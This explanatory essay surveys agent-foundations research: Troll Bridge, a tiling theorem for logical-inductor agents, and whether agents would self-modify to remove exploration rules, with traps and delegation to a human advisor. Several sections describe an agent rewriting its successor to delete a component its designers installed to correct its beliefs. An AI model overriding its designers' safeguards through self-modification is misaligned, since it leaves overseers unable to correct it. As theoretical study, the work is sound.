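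Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. If a proof of X appeared, its conditional expectation for crossing would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could remain at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, and the bridge would hold. Step 3 fails in Demski's proposal because the proof need not change the agent's choice, even though it changes the conditional expectation. In Appel's inductor, the step fails because a proof need not change what the agent expects.

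Since the argument fails, no proof of X appears. The conditional expectation can then also stay at 10, and the agent never has to act against a proof it has seen. A commenter worried that such an agent would ignore conclusive evidence. Demski replied that its counterfactuals would be "wrong in logic" but not in reality. They have to predict correctly what happens when the agent does take an action, and many safe crossings would support the prediction of 10.

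The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations disagreed. Demski answers that this would punish any agent that did not decide by conditional expectations alone, and that agents that did would refuse to cross anyway. No agent could cross safely, so refusing would be correct.

The proposal lacks a rule for forming counterfactual expectations. The weakest requirement Demski considers is that if B would counterfactually lead to A, and B happens, then A happens too. This lets the agent cross, but it also allows the two kinds of expectation to disagree in practice, which he wants to exclude. Extra constraints would have to make them converge when the agent gets good feedback, without letting a proof determine the counterfactual directly, since that would restore step 3. Demski had not found such constraints when he wrote the post. Even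 with a suitable rule, an agent that began with a low counterfactual expectation for crossing might never try the bridge without forced exploration.

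## What does the tiling theorem for logical inductors prove, and what does it assume?

An agent has little reason to rewrite itself if it expects its own later choices to be at least as good as any replacement's. Sam Eisenstat proved a limited theorem of this kind for an agent that is built on a logical inductor and never explores. Under certain conditions, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by letting another procedure make its next few choices before it takes over again. Appel published the proof in June 2018 with a commentary on why it is hard to extend.

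### An agent whose utility is a function of its actions

Each day the agent takes action 0 or action 1. Its utility is a computable function of the whole infinite sequence of its actions, with values between 0 and 1. The function is also continuous, meaning that a long enough initial run of actions determines the utility to any desired precision. For example, the right action might earn ½ on day 1, ¼ on day 2, ⅛ on day 3 and so on. The agent's actions after day 20 can then change its utility by less than one millionth in total.

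Because the function is explicit, the inductor can estimate its value for any sequence, including those the agent will not follow. Eₙ U(past, 0, own) is the estimate on day n of the function's value given the agent's actual past actions, action 0 today, and whatever the agent's own program chooses from tomorrow on. The agent compares this with Eₙ U(past, 1, own) and takes the action with the higher estimate, or action 0 if the estimates are equal.

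Eisenstat changes the usual set-up in two ways. First, the traders know the agent's past actions. Without this information, they might not even find the sentences about the agent's actual history, because the number of possible histories doubles every day and recomputing the agent's choices may take a trader more time than it is allowed.

Second, he rescales the utility each day. By continuity, any two plans that share a long past have almost the same utility. In the limit no plan would look better than any other, and the theorem would be true even of an agent that always took the worse action. So let δ(n) be an upper bound on how much today's and all later actions can still change the utility. In simplified form, the rescaled utility of a plan is

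½ + (utility of the plan − utility of the agent's own plan) / 2δ(n)

The agent's own plan scores ½, and every other plan scores between 0 and 1. In the example, a wrong action on day n lowers utility by 2⁻ⁿ when twice that much is still at stake, so it lowers rescaled utility by ¼, whatever the day. (Appel's formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would give better actions lower scores and is probably a slip.) All estimates below are of rescaled utility.

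### What the theorem states

Let B be any efficient procedure that outputs an action for each day. Fix a number of days c, say five. The theorem states that

Eₙ U(past, own) ≳ Eₙ U(past, B for c days, own)

The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, up to an error that shrinks to zero as n grows. So any gain the agent expects from giving B its next five choices shrinks to zero or turns into a loss.

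The theorem assumes that the inductor's utility estimates for two descriptions of the same action converge. If the agent is going to take action 0 today, the inductor can estimate the utility of "action 0" and the utility of "whatever I do today". If the best action has an estimate of 0.7, the estimate for "whatever I do today" must approach 0.7 as well.

This must remain true if we replace up to about c of the agent's most recent actions with any others. With c = 5, there are 32 altered histories. The two estimates must converge in all of them, at a rate with an efficiently computable bound.

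### The proof, for one day and then two

Suppose first that B would choose only today's action.

1. The estimate for "whatever I do" is approximately the estimate for the specific action that the agent will take. This is the starting assumption, applied to the true history.
2. That estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the specific action that B outputs, because the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
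3. The estimate for B's specific action is approximately the estimate for "whatever B outputs". B is efficient, so traders can work out its action and bet that the two are equal. A theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues guarantees that estimates of provably equal quantities converge.

So the agent does not expect to gain by letting B make one choice. The plans "B chooses today, then the agent" and "B chooses today and tomorrow, then the agent" differ only in who chooses tomorrow, and today's agent does not know what it would choose then.

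4. By the first self-trust theorem, today's estimate for each plan is approximately what the agent expects tomorrow's estimate to be.
5. The agent works out B's action for today and inserts it into the history. Tomorrow's estimates are then about a history in which B's action has already happened.
6. In that history, tomorrow's estimate for "whatever I do" is approximately its estimate for the specific action that the agent would take. This is the starting assumption again, now applied to a history that the agent might not have chosen.
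7. Tomorrow's agent also takes the action with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the one for B's second action.
8. The first self-trust theorem turns these comparisons of tomorrow's estimates back into a comparison of today's.

"B today, then me" is therefore at least as good as "B for two days, then me", and by steps 1 to 3 the agent's own plan is at least as good as either. The same argument extends to a third day, a fourth, and so on, until the history contains more of B's actions than the starting assumption covers.

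The proof uses only the first self-trust theorem. A reasoner can satisfy that theorem's equation for a single sentence while expecting its later self to be wrong, but the proof applies the equation to the utility of a plan that includes tomorrow's choice, which is a much stricter test. Suppose today's agent were sure that tomorrow's agent would believe the opposite of the truth about some bet, and so lose it. Today's agent would give a low estimate of the utility of letting tomorrow's agent choose, but would expect tomorrow's estimate to be high, a mismatch that a logical inductor cannot maintain.

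The proof needs a bound on the rate of convergence because steps 5 to 7 compare tomorrow's estimates, while the conclusion is about what today's agent expects those estimates to be. Today's expectations reliably reflect a relation between later estimates if that relation provably holds, so the gap between the estimates needs a definite bound. For step 5, Appel argues that traders could exploit a gap that closed too slowly, but he adds that he has not checked this rigorously. He found no such argument for step 6, so the theorem assumes a bound there.

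The agent's memory also limits the proof. If the agent explicitly records only its last few actions and describes everything earlier as "whatever I did", the proof covers only about as many days as the record does. A later agent that had forgotten when B took over would assume it had made those choices itself, so its estimates would be about the wrong history.

### Which replacements the theorem covers

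B's actions depend only on the date. If B consulted the inductor's later prices, step 5 would fail for a plan of several days, because today's agent doesn't know those prices and can't work out what B would do. A procedure that reacted to its surroundings would cause a similar problem, since the agent would have to simulate the surroundings too. The theorem therefore covers only replacements that the agent can already simulate in full. Appel calls this "a pretty severe restriction" that avoids almost all the hard parts of tiling.

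It also means that the theorem does not directly settle the question about exploration. An agent that explores when the sentence Sₙ is true consults the price of Sₙ, and a version that never explores still chooses by the inductor's estimates. B cannot stand for either one, so the theorem does not cover comparisons between an agent and a successor that differs only in whether it explores. It does cover comparisons between the agent and a fixed list of actions, or a simple rule such as "always take action 1".

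### Competence in unfamiliar histories

In most environments, the starting assumption is reasonable for the true history. If the estimate for "whatever I do" differed from the estimate for the action the agent then took, traders could buy the lower one and sell the higher one, and they would profit once the agent acted.

The altered histories are different because the agent has not experienced them. Appel describes the assumption as "limited off-policy competence", meaning some accuracy about actions that the agent would not normally take. Exploration was supposed to provide that accuracy. The theorem does not include exploration, and assumes that the inductor can handle unfamiliar histories without it.

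The assumption requires only that two estimates agree, even if both are wrong. But an inductor that cannot predict its own behaviour in a strange situation may still violate it. Suppose B has made the last three choices and left the agent in a situation it would never have reached by itself. The best action there has an estimate of 0.6, but the inductor wrongly expects the agent to blunder, so its estimate for "whatever I do" is 0.3. If B's next action has an estimate of 0.5, letting B continue looks better than letting the agent take over. Step 6 then fails, and the agent may prefer a long handover even though it would not prefer a short one.

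This matters most when an agent decides whether to rewrite its own code, the kind of decision tiling is about, because the agent may have no past rewrites to learn from.

### Working out what the other action would have done

The explicit utility function makes the assumption less demanding. In Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, bets about taking 10 lapse whenever the agent takes 5, so the wealthy trader never has to pay. Here a trader can bet on the function's value with 10 inserted as today's action. That value is a mathematical fact, so the bet is settled whatever the agent does. A trader who bet that taking 10 yields nothing would lose money every day, and the agent would learn to take 10 without exploring. Appel notes that such an agent also learns to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge. In XOR blackmail, it recomputes the days on which it paid, finds that it would have been richer by refusing,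 and stops paying.

The agent's own behaviour remains uncertain. The value of "whatever I do" in an altered history depends on what the agent's program would choose there, and finding that out means running the program on that history. This can take a long time, so the correction may come late.

The function also cannot properly represent a predictor. An environment can contain a simulation of the agent, but when the agent inserts a different action, the simulation's output stays the same. In the version of Newcomb's problem where a full box is worth 10 and leaving the second prize behind costs 1, the agent gets 9 on a day when it takes one box and the box is full. It then inserts "take both" into the function. The box is still full, because the predictor simulated the real agent, so the result is 10. On a day when the box is empty, taking both is again better by 1. The agent learns to take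 both boxes, after which the box is always empty.

Appel compares this to causal decision theory with "magical free will", since the action fed into the function can vary freely while every prediction stays fixed. Treating utility as an unknown constant and conditioning on the action would give evidential decision theory, and making utility a function of the agent's whole policy would correspond to policy selection. The theorem therefore does not cover the problems where predictors gave the agent its clearest reasons to change its decision rule.

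### When whatever the agent does is wrong

A simulation inside the environment can also make the starting assumption false for the true history. Suppose the environment computes which action the agent will take, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for the other. If the inductor gave action 0 a high probability, action 1 would look better and the agent would take it. The probabilities therefore settle near one half, as they do for the paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own prices, and the estimated reward for each specific action is about ½. But the inductor also learns that "whatever I do" always gets 0, so its estimate for "whatever I do" stays about ½ below its estimate for each specific action.

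The theorem's conclusion also fails, because the agent would do better to hand control to a procedure that always takes action 0. That procedure has an expected payoff of ½, since the environment continues to simulate the original agent and penalize that agent's choices.

Appel's follow-up, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), describes the same mismatch in matching pennies against a powerful predictor, and points out that conditional expectations remove it. The agent expects to earn 0 given that it picks heads, because the predictor will have foreseen heads. It also expects 0 for tails and for "whatever I pick", so its estimates agree. Conditioning also lets the prediction change with the action, which the explicit function does not allow. But bets about untaken actions lapse again, so the agent needs exploration to learn about those actions.

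### How often does a run of unusual actions occur?

To repeat the proof with conditional expectations, the agent would need an estimate for each run of actions that B might choose, conditional on taking that run itself. Suppose the agent explores with probability ε = 0.01 each day, and when it explores, it takes either of two actions with equal probability. An action that it would not otherwise choose then has a probability of 0.005. If the days are independent, a given run of five such actions has a probability of 0.005⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻¹².

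A conditional expectation divides by this probability. The table shows how a numerator error of one in a million affects an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1.

| Length of the run of unusual actions | Probability | Error in the conditional expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.000025 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,600 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² | 320,000 |

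The error is harmless for a single unusual action, but for a run of three it is already larger than the whole range of possible utilities, so the estimate contains no information about what the run would achieve. To estimate the value of a run of five to within 0.01, the inductor would need a numerator accurate to about 3 parts in 10¹⁴. It would also have to wait a long time, because such a run begins on only about one day in 320 billion. Some runs are less rare. A procedure that agrees with the agent on four days out of five needs only one unusual action, but it also hardly differs from the agent.

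These figures don't rule out a theorem about the limit, because with ε and c fixed, errors that shrink to zero still shrink to zero after the division. But the agent would have to wait an extremely long time before the theorem was of any use.

Exploring in blocks would help. Suppose the agent starts a block with probability 0.002 a day and then takes five random actions in a row. It still explores on about 1% of days, but a given sequence of five actions now has a probability of 0.002 × (½)⁵, or about 0.00006, of starting on any day. A numerator error of one in a million then shifts the estimate by only 0.016. But the agent can tell when it is in the middle of a block. If it could hand over its next few choices then, it would expect to gain by giving them to almost any sensible procedure.

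### What exploration would cost in the proof

Steps 2 and 7 both rely on the agent in Eisenstat's theorem taking the action with the highest estimate. If the agent explored in the ordinary way, with the explicit utility function left in place, it would sometimes take a different action.

Let g be the gap between the estimates for the better and the worse action. On a day when exploration picks the worse action and B would have picked the better one, step 2 is wrong by g. Step 1 also fails, because the inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore. Its estimate for "whatever I do" is therefore an average, the better action's estimate minus εg/2, which doesn't equal the estimate for either action the agent might take. Since the agent never stops exploring, the discrepancy doesn't shrink.

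Leaving out the action that the agent actually takes partly repairs the proof. The estimate for "whatever I do" is at most εg/2 below the estimate for the better action, and B's action is no better than that one. So the agent expects to gain at most εg/2 by giving B today's choice. If a corresponding version of the starting assumption holds in the altered histories, the same amount is lost at step 7 on each later day. Because g is at most 1, the total over c days is at most cε/2, which is 0.025 for five days and ε = 0.01.

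Some of this loss is real, so a better proof could not remove it. In the example where the right action earns ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, suppose B always takes the right action, while the exploring agent takes the wrong one with probability 0.005 each day. After rescaling, a wrong action today loses ¼, one tomorrow loses ⅛, and so on, so the agent expects to gain about 0.0024 by giving B its next five choices. This expected gain is the same on day 10 and on day 10 million, so an agent that explores at a constant rate narrowly fails the theorem's test.

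Exploring also teaches the agent nothing about payoffs that it could not have computed, since it can insert either action into the utility function and work out the result. The theorem's setting therefore includes the losses from exploration but not the reason to explore, so the result is poor evidence that an agent would abandon exploration in a setting where it learns only from what it does.

If the probability of exploring shrinks to zero, the loss at steps 2 and 7 does too, and the original conclusion holds again. But exploration that fades may not give the agent enough experience for its conditional estimates. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n on day n. It tries each action infinitely often, but the probability that it takes a given pair of unusual actions on days n and n + 1 is only about 1/(4n²), and the expected number of such pairs over all time is ¼. Garrabrant's density-zero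 scheme has much the same problem. The squares of its exploration probabilities add up to at most 1 + ¼ + ⅑ + ..., or about 1.64, so the expected number of such pairs is at most 0.41, and an agent could follow the scheme forever without seeing what happens when it takes two unusual actions in a row.

A slower decline avoids this problem for any fixed c. For runs of five, the agent could explore with probability n^(−1/5), so that a given run has a probability of about 1/(32n) and keeps recurring. The loss from exploration in the proof still tends to zero, but very slowly. The agent would explore on 10% of days around day 100,000, and on 1% of days only around day 10 billion.

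### From five days to a lifetime

A successor usually takes over for good, whereas c in the theorem is fixed. If c grew so that on day n the agent trusted itself for the next n days, the starting assumption would have to hold in more altered histories as n increased. For any one procedure B, these are only the histories that B would produce, not all 2ⁿ, but their number still grows with n, and nothing guarantees that the estimates converge equally fast in all of them. Appel considers a case in which the nth pair of estimates takes 2ⁿ days to come close together, while the proof needs one more pair each day. On day 1,000, the proof would need 1,000 pairs, but only nine would be close enough.

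He illustrates the difficulty with a swimmer and a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would get there, but still stay on the beach, and be worse off for it, because they don't fully trust themselves to keep swimming at every stage and not to drown for some unknown reason. The proof establishes trust one day at a time, so a small doubt about each day becomes a large doubt about the whole journey. A swimmer who is 99% sure of continuing each day has a 95% chance of lasting five days and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500.

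In Appel's version, the doubt comes from estimates that have not yet converged, and for any single day it fades as the inductor improves. Exploration at a constant rate would make the doubt permanent and accurate. If one wrong action drowns the swimmer, and exploration causes one with probability 0.005 a day, the chance of surviving 500 days is about 8%, whereas a swimmer with a fixed instruction to keep swimming would always complete the swim.

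## Would an agent build a successor that still explores?

An agent that foresees that exploring could be fatal has a reason to build a successor that doesn't explore. In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel predicts that any agent with an exploration rule would "self-modify it away as it grew up". He argues that exploring lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimates. An agent that never stops exploring will also eventually try everything, including launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground and overwriting its own code with random bits. Demski wasn't convinced, and replied in the comments that the agent will keep exploration if it is useful and the agent can recognise this.

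The difficulty is that the agent has to judge exploration by its present estimates, which are what exploration is supposed to correct.

### Keeping or removing the rule

Suppose the agent can choose between two successors for the 5-and-10 problem, where taking 5 yields utility 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The first must take 5 on 1% of days and 10 on another 1%, whatever its estimates are, and takes the action that looks better on the remaining 98%. The second always takes the action that looks better.

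| The agent's belief | Expected daily utility with exploration | Expected daily utility without | Actual daily utility with exploration | Actual daily utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yields 1 (true) | 0.995 | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| 10 yields 0 (false) | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0.505 at first, 0.995 after learning | 0.5 forever |

Under either belief, the agent expects to gain 0.005 a day by removing exploration, so this preference is not evidence that it has nothing left to learn. If its belief is false, removing exploration makes the error permanent. The successor takes 5 every day, so bets about 10 are called off and the estimate for 10 stays at 0. The successor would not restore exploration, because it would make the same comparison as the agent.

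Removing exploration carries some risk even when the agent's belief is true. A wealthy trader could keep its money out of the market while the agent explores and bet against 10 once exploration ends. The estimate for 10 would fall, the agent would switch to 5, and the trader's bets would lapse as they did in Garrabrant's example.

Appel's first argument correctly describes what the agent would expect. He illustrates it with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which assigns a probability to every computable environment. AIXI chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its beliefs, so it cannot expect to gain from an added exploration rule. But an agent can prefer to remove its exploration rule for this reason and still be badly wrong about what its actions lead to.

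### What a trial is worth

The comparison above gives the agent a fixed belief about 10 and leaves out what the successor might learn. Suppose instead that the agent is unsure. It assigns probability q to 10 being worth 1 in every round, and probability 1 − q to 10 being worth 0 in every round. It has N rounds left and cares about its total payoff.

If it always takes 5, it gets N/2. If it tries 10 in the first round and then takes whichever action is better, it expects

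qN + (1 − q)(N − 1)/2

The trial is worthwhile when this is more than N/2, that is, when q is greater than 1/(N + 1). With one round left, the agent should try 10 only if it thinks success is more likely than not. With 99 rounds left, a probability above 1% is enough, and with 999 rounds, one above 0.1%. The threshold falls because of the value of information. The trial loses at most half a unit of utility, but a success adds utility in every remaining round.

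Appel regards this as the true reason to explore. The agent should try an action when it believes the action is not a trap and what it learns will be worth more than the immediate loss. As Demski and Garrabrant also note, AIXI needs no special rule to explore this way, because it cares about future reward. An agent that reasoned like this could remove forced exploration from its successor and still have the successor try 10 once, but the successor would have no reason to repeat the trial on 1% of days forever.

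But the agent must have some doubt about its low estimate, because if q is exactly zero, no number of rounds makes the trial worthwhile. In Garrabrant's example, the wealthy trader held the probability of a good result from 10 at 1%, so an agent planning over 100 rounds or more would try 10. The trader could respond by lowering the probability to 0.01%, which would deter any agent planning over fewer than 10,000 rounds. The lower price costs the trader nothing extra as long as the bets lapse. Planning ahead therefore makes the trader's task harder but, unlike forced exploration, does not rule out spurious beliefs.

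In the standard set-up for agents built on logical inductors, the agent on each day cares only about that day's utility, so the set-up leaves out the value of information. The agent always decides as if N were 1 and would never try 10 for the sake of later rounds. Neither Appel's motive for removing exploration nor Demski's for keeping it applies here. Appel concludes that the theory needs a single score for all rounds together, which it also needs to represent traps.

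### The comparison with transparent Newcomb

Demski's main argument concerns the chicken rule, which makes a proof-based agent take any action it has proved it will not take. He doubts that such an agent could decide anything without the rule. If the agent removed the rule and then proved that it would not take 5, it could also prove every claim about what taking 5 leads to. An agent that understood this would see that removing the rule would destroy its ability to compare alternatives.

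He compares the choice to transparent Newcomb. An agent looking at a full box would gain by taking both prizes, but the predictor never shows a full box to an agent that would do that. How the agent would respond to a full box therefore determines whether it is shown one.

The chicken rule works in the same way. If the agent found a proof that it will not take 5, the rule would make it take 5 and lose half a unit of utility, so the rule looks foolish from that position. But because the agent would follow the rule, sound axioms cannot yield such a proof, so the agent never reaches that position and can compare its actions normally. An agent would keep the rule if it evaluated its whole policy in advance, but would delete it if it evaluated the rule only at the moment when it applied.

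Demski thinks the same considerations apply to exploration. On an exploring day the agent may take 5 and lose half a unit, but exploring makes its estimates accurate on the other days. An agent that judged the rule only by its results on exploring days would see the loss and miss this benefit.

The analogy is imperfect because an agent loses nothing by keeping the chicken rule if the axioms are sound, whereas it loses 0.005 a day by exploring in the example above, and far more if there are traps. The argument shows that an agent shouldn't judge exploration only by the days on which it explores, but it does not show that the benefit on the other days exceeds the loss.

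Demski finds it somewhat plausible that an agent could depend on the chicken rule in general and still choose not to use it in problems like Troll Bridge. He also warns that exploration and the chicken rule may turn out to be less alike than they seem. The theory of tiling for proof-based agents depends heavily on Löb's theorem, and Sam Eisenstat had pointed out to him that the theorem fails if "provable" is replaced with "has a probability of at least 0.95". The usual proof relies on B being provable whenever A and "if A then B" both are, but if those two each have a probability of 0.95, the probability of B may be only 0.90. So we might learn little about exploration from results on whether the chicken rule tiles.

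### Removing exploration is an untried action

The agent in the table knew how removing exploration would change its behaviour. An agent built on a logical inductor would have to estimate this, and it may never have removed an exploration rule before. Its expected utility conditional on removing the rule can then be as spurious as its expected utility conditional on taking 10.

The error can lead the agent either to keep its exploration rule or to remove it. If a wealthy trader bet that agents without exploration earn nothing, the agent would keep exploring, possibly the correct choice but made for a bad reason, and the bet would lapse. If the trader bet that removing the rule leads to a utility of 1 when it leads to 0.5, the agent would remove it, and the trader would lose money once the results came in. But the agent might then have a correct belief about removal and a false one about 10,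 with no exploration rule to correct the false one.

If the agent also explores this choice, by removing the rule at random now and then, it will eventually remove the rule by chance, whether or not that is a good idea. The agent can take a ten-dollar bill one day and a five the next, but once the rule is gone it makes no more random trials, including trials of putting the rule back. If it faces the choice once a day and explores removal with probability 1%, the chance that the rule survives 500 days is less than 1%. The designer could exempt the rule from these trials, but then the agent would have no direct experience of operating without it.

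So Appel's prediction may come true for a reason he does not give, or it may fail because the agent expects, without grounds, that changing its code would turn out badly.

### Traps

Appel's second argument, about catastrophe, does not depend on small daily losses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent receives 1 in every round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it receives 0 forever, whatever it does afterwards. An agent that knows this and still takes b with probability 1% in each round will receive reward for 99 rounds on average before it takes b. If it could otherwise have received reward for a million rounds, removing exploration would save nearly all of that reward.

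An agent that doesn't know which action is the trap is in a worse position. A second environment is identical to the first except that a and b are swapped. The agent's first action ruins it in one of the two environments, and it can't run a trial beforehand to find out which one it is in. Kosoy measures performance by regret, the difference between the agent's expected utility and that of the best policy for the environment. Every algorithm has regret proportional to the number of rounds in at least one of these two environments.

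Slowing exploration down does not remove the danger. Suppose the trials are independent and the agent takes the trap action with probability 1/n on day n, starting on day 2. Its chance of surviving through day N is

½ × ⅔ × ¾ × ... × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

which shrinks to zero. If it takes the action with probability 2⁻ⁿ from day 1, it has about a 29% chance of surviving forever. But that is the schedule under which a wealthy trader can outlast the agent's trials. The trader's ruin and the agent's ruin depend on the same condition, an infinite expected number of trials. An agent that explores enough to correct every possible false belief about an action is therefore certain to take that action eventually, even if it is fatal.

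Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much more general result. It concerns agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, which means that their expected future reward approaches the best still available from wherever they are. This is a lenient standard, since even an agent in a trap can meet it, once nothing it could do would help. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, a course of action whose value approaches the maximum possible reward forever. Under that assumption, any event you care to name will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. The proof has two parts. The first shows that the agent must try everything:

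1. Choose any computable course of action, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent follows this course in that situation only seven times and then never again.
2. There is another computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth trial, and after that gives the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the eighth trial, so it has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way in both.
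4. In the second environment it therefore keeps missing a chance of maximum reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption, and the same argument works for any finite number of trials.

The second part applies this to destruction. If some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving k separate trials is at most 0.99ᵏ, which tends to zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can no longer do anything to destroy itself has lost much of its power to act. They compare it to a mental hospital patient whom the staff do not trust with a pen.

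The result does not apply directly to LIEDT, the standard exploring agent built on a logical inductor, because no theorem guarantees that LIEDT is optimal in every computable environment. But ε-exploration at a constant rate makes LIEDT try every action again and again, which is what the first part of the proof establishes for other agents. The second part then applies to any single action that is dangerous every time the agent takes it.

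The theorem supports Appel's view that endless exploration is a bad policy in a world with traps, but it gives no reason to stop at any particular time and doesn't show that an agent would recognise the danger. One of its authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An agent that must perform well in every computable world has to jump, while one with good reason to believe in ordinary gravity can decline.

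### Leaving exploration to a Bayesian planner

As a substitute, Appel prefers something like AIXI, which explores only when it expects to benefit. Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent, with payoffs much like those of the 5-and-10 problem. One action always yields 0.5, while the other yields 0 before some unknown day and 1 from that day on. The agent assigns probability ½ to that day never coming and ¼ to its having already come, and it discounts rewards by 10% per day.

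At the start, the safe action is worth 0.5. Trying the risky action once, and sticking with it if it works, is worth 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the risky action on day 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never yield anything. Another trial is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop for good. There is still about a 1% chance that the risky action would later have started to yield 1. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop.

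A planner like this depends heavily on its initial beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that for any computable policy, even a bad one, some initial beliefs make AIXI follow it as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. They call such beliefs a dogmatic prior. The prior gives a high probability to an environment that looks ordinary while the agent follows the policy but sends the agent to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever, as soon as it deviates.

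If the policy is "always take 5" and the threshold is 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell. The hell environment and the ordinary mixture of environments are constructed to make identical predictions as long as the agent keeps taking 5, so nothing it sees can change the 99%. The agent estimates that taking 10 has a value of at most 0.0099 and taking 5 has a value of 0.5, so it takes 5 forever.

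The value of information gives this agent no extra reason to explore, even over a very long life. In the earlier calculation, the agent lost half a unit if the trial failed, and more rounds made the trial more attractive. If failure means hell, the agent loses every later round as well. The trial then has an expected total of qN, compared with N/2 for always taking 5, so it is the better choice only if q is above ½, however large N is.

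Appel admits that this failure resembles that of an agent at the mercy of a wealthy trader, and that exploration steps would solve it. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, and that its regret grows more slowly than time if the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes. Cohen and colleagues show that the same agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated if the environment does not let it recover.

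These additions also help by the designer's standards but not by the agent's. An agent with a dogmatic prior expects an exploring successor to lose nearly everything the first time it deviates, so it would, given the chance, remove the component meant to correct that prior. Agents that need exploration more may have a stronger preference for removing it.

### Can evidence rule out imaginary traps?

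Appel doubts that a mature agent would hold groundless fears for long. An agent can learn about most real traps from safer evidence. Small tests in uninhabited places can teach it about a nuclear arsenal, and experiments at lower energies can teach it about a dangerous particle accelerator. A belief that one harmless-looking action is fatal survives only if no other evidence bears on it. For that belief to be true, an extra physical law must apply to that action and nothing else, and a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives this a low probability. If the law takes 20 bits to write down, the probability falls by a factor of about a million.

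This is a good argument for a sensible prior, but a hypothesis's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter obtain their dogmatic prior by choosing a language in which hell has a very short description. With a threshold of 0.01, ordinary programs need to be only about seven bits longer in this language than in the original. Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but report that attempts to define a natural one have failed.

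Vanessa Kosoy, who also commented on Appel's post, thinks he underestimates traps. Like Eisenstat, she worries that some simple hypotheses might predict well until a critical moment and then try to manipulate the agent. The agent's decision at such a moment is irreversible, and clues from smaller experiments don't help it decide, because a manipulative hypothesis would predict those experiments correctly.

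Her second objection is that whether something counts as a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and to hell with probability 30%, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If we treat this as one environment governed by chance, A is the better choice. If we treat it as a mixture of deterministic environments, A is a trap in some of them, and no agent can learn which one it is in before it acts. She also gives a physical example. Perhaps our universe can escape heat death only through a controlled collapse of the vacuum, and we can test whether that would work only with experiments that might set off an uncontrolled collapse.

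Kosoy concludes that we cannot realistically build an agent that is almost certain to deal with every trap. We can aim for one that does as well as possible according to our present beliefs. By that standard, a successor that explores is acceptable if its designers expect the exploration to be worth the risk, and the successor's own view carries no special weight. But an agent that can rewrite itself will act on its own view, so it will follow the designers' judgement only if it starts with beliefs close to theirs.

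### Asking somebody who knows

Appel and Kosoy agree that one remedy is to let a human handle some of the early risks for the agent. In Kosoy's version, the agent can delegate any action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have some small minimum probability of taking an action that is best in the long term.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. It picks one of the rest at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks that every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action, which makes the action safe because the advisor takes only safe actions. If the check fails, the agent delegates to the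 advisor.

One delegation is enough in the example with two environments. The agent cannot tell whether a or b is the trap, so it lets the advisor act. The advisor takes a, which it would never do if a were the trap, so the agent can safely take a from then on.

Kosoy proves that, for an agent planning over about T rounds, total regret grows no faster than T to the power ¾ and the number of delegations grows roughly as T to the power ¼. If T is 100 million, these powers are a million and 100, but the actual bounds also include factors that rise steeply with the number of hypotheses. The proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular planning horizon.

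Delegation can also pass the test that forced exploration fails, because an agent may want to keep it based on its own estimates. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds left and is 99% sure that taking 10 leads to hell, in which case the advisor always takes 5. The other 1% is the possibility that 10 yields 1 and the advisor takes it half the time. If the agent tried 10 itself, it would expect a total of 1, instead of the 50 it would get by always taking 5. If it delegates the first round and 10 leads to hell, it loses nothing, because the advisor takes 5. If 10 is safe, the advisor has an even chance of taking it, and the agent then gains 50 over its lifetime. The expected gain from delegating is 0.01 × 0.5 × 50, or 0.25, so even an agent this afraid of 10 would prefer to build a successor that can delegate.

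This depends on the agent trusting the advisor under every hypothesis it considers. If it also thought the advisor might enter hell by mistake, delegating would look nearly as dangerous as exploring. Any loss from asking, such as a fee of half a unit, would also outweigh the gain in this example.

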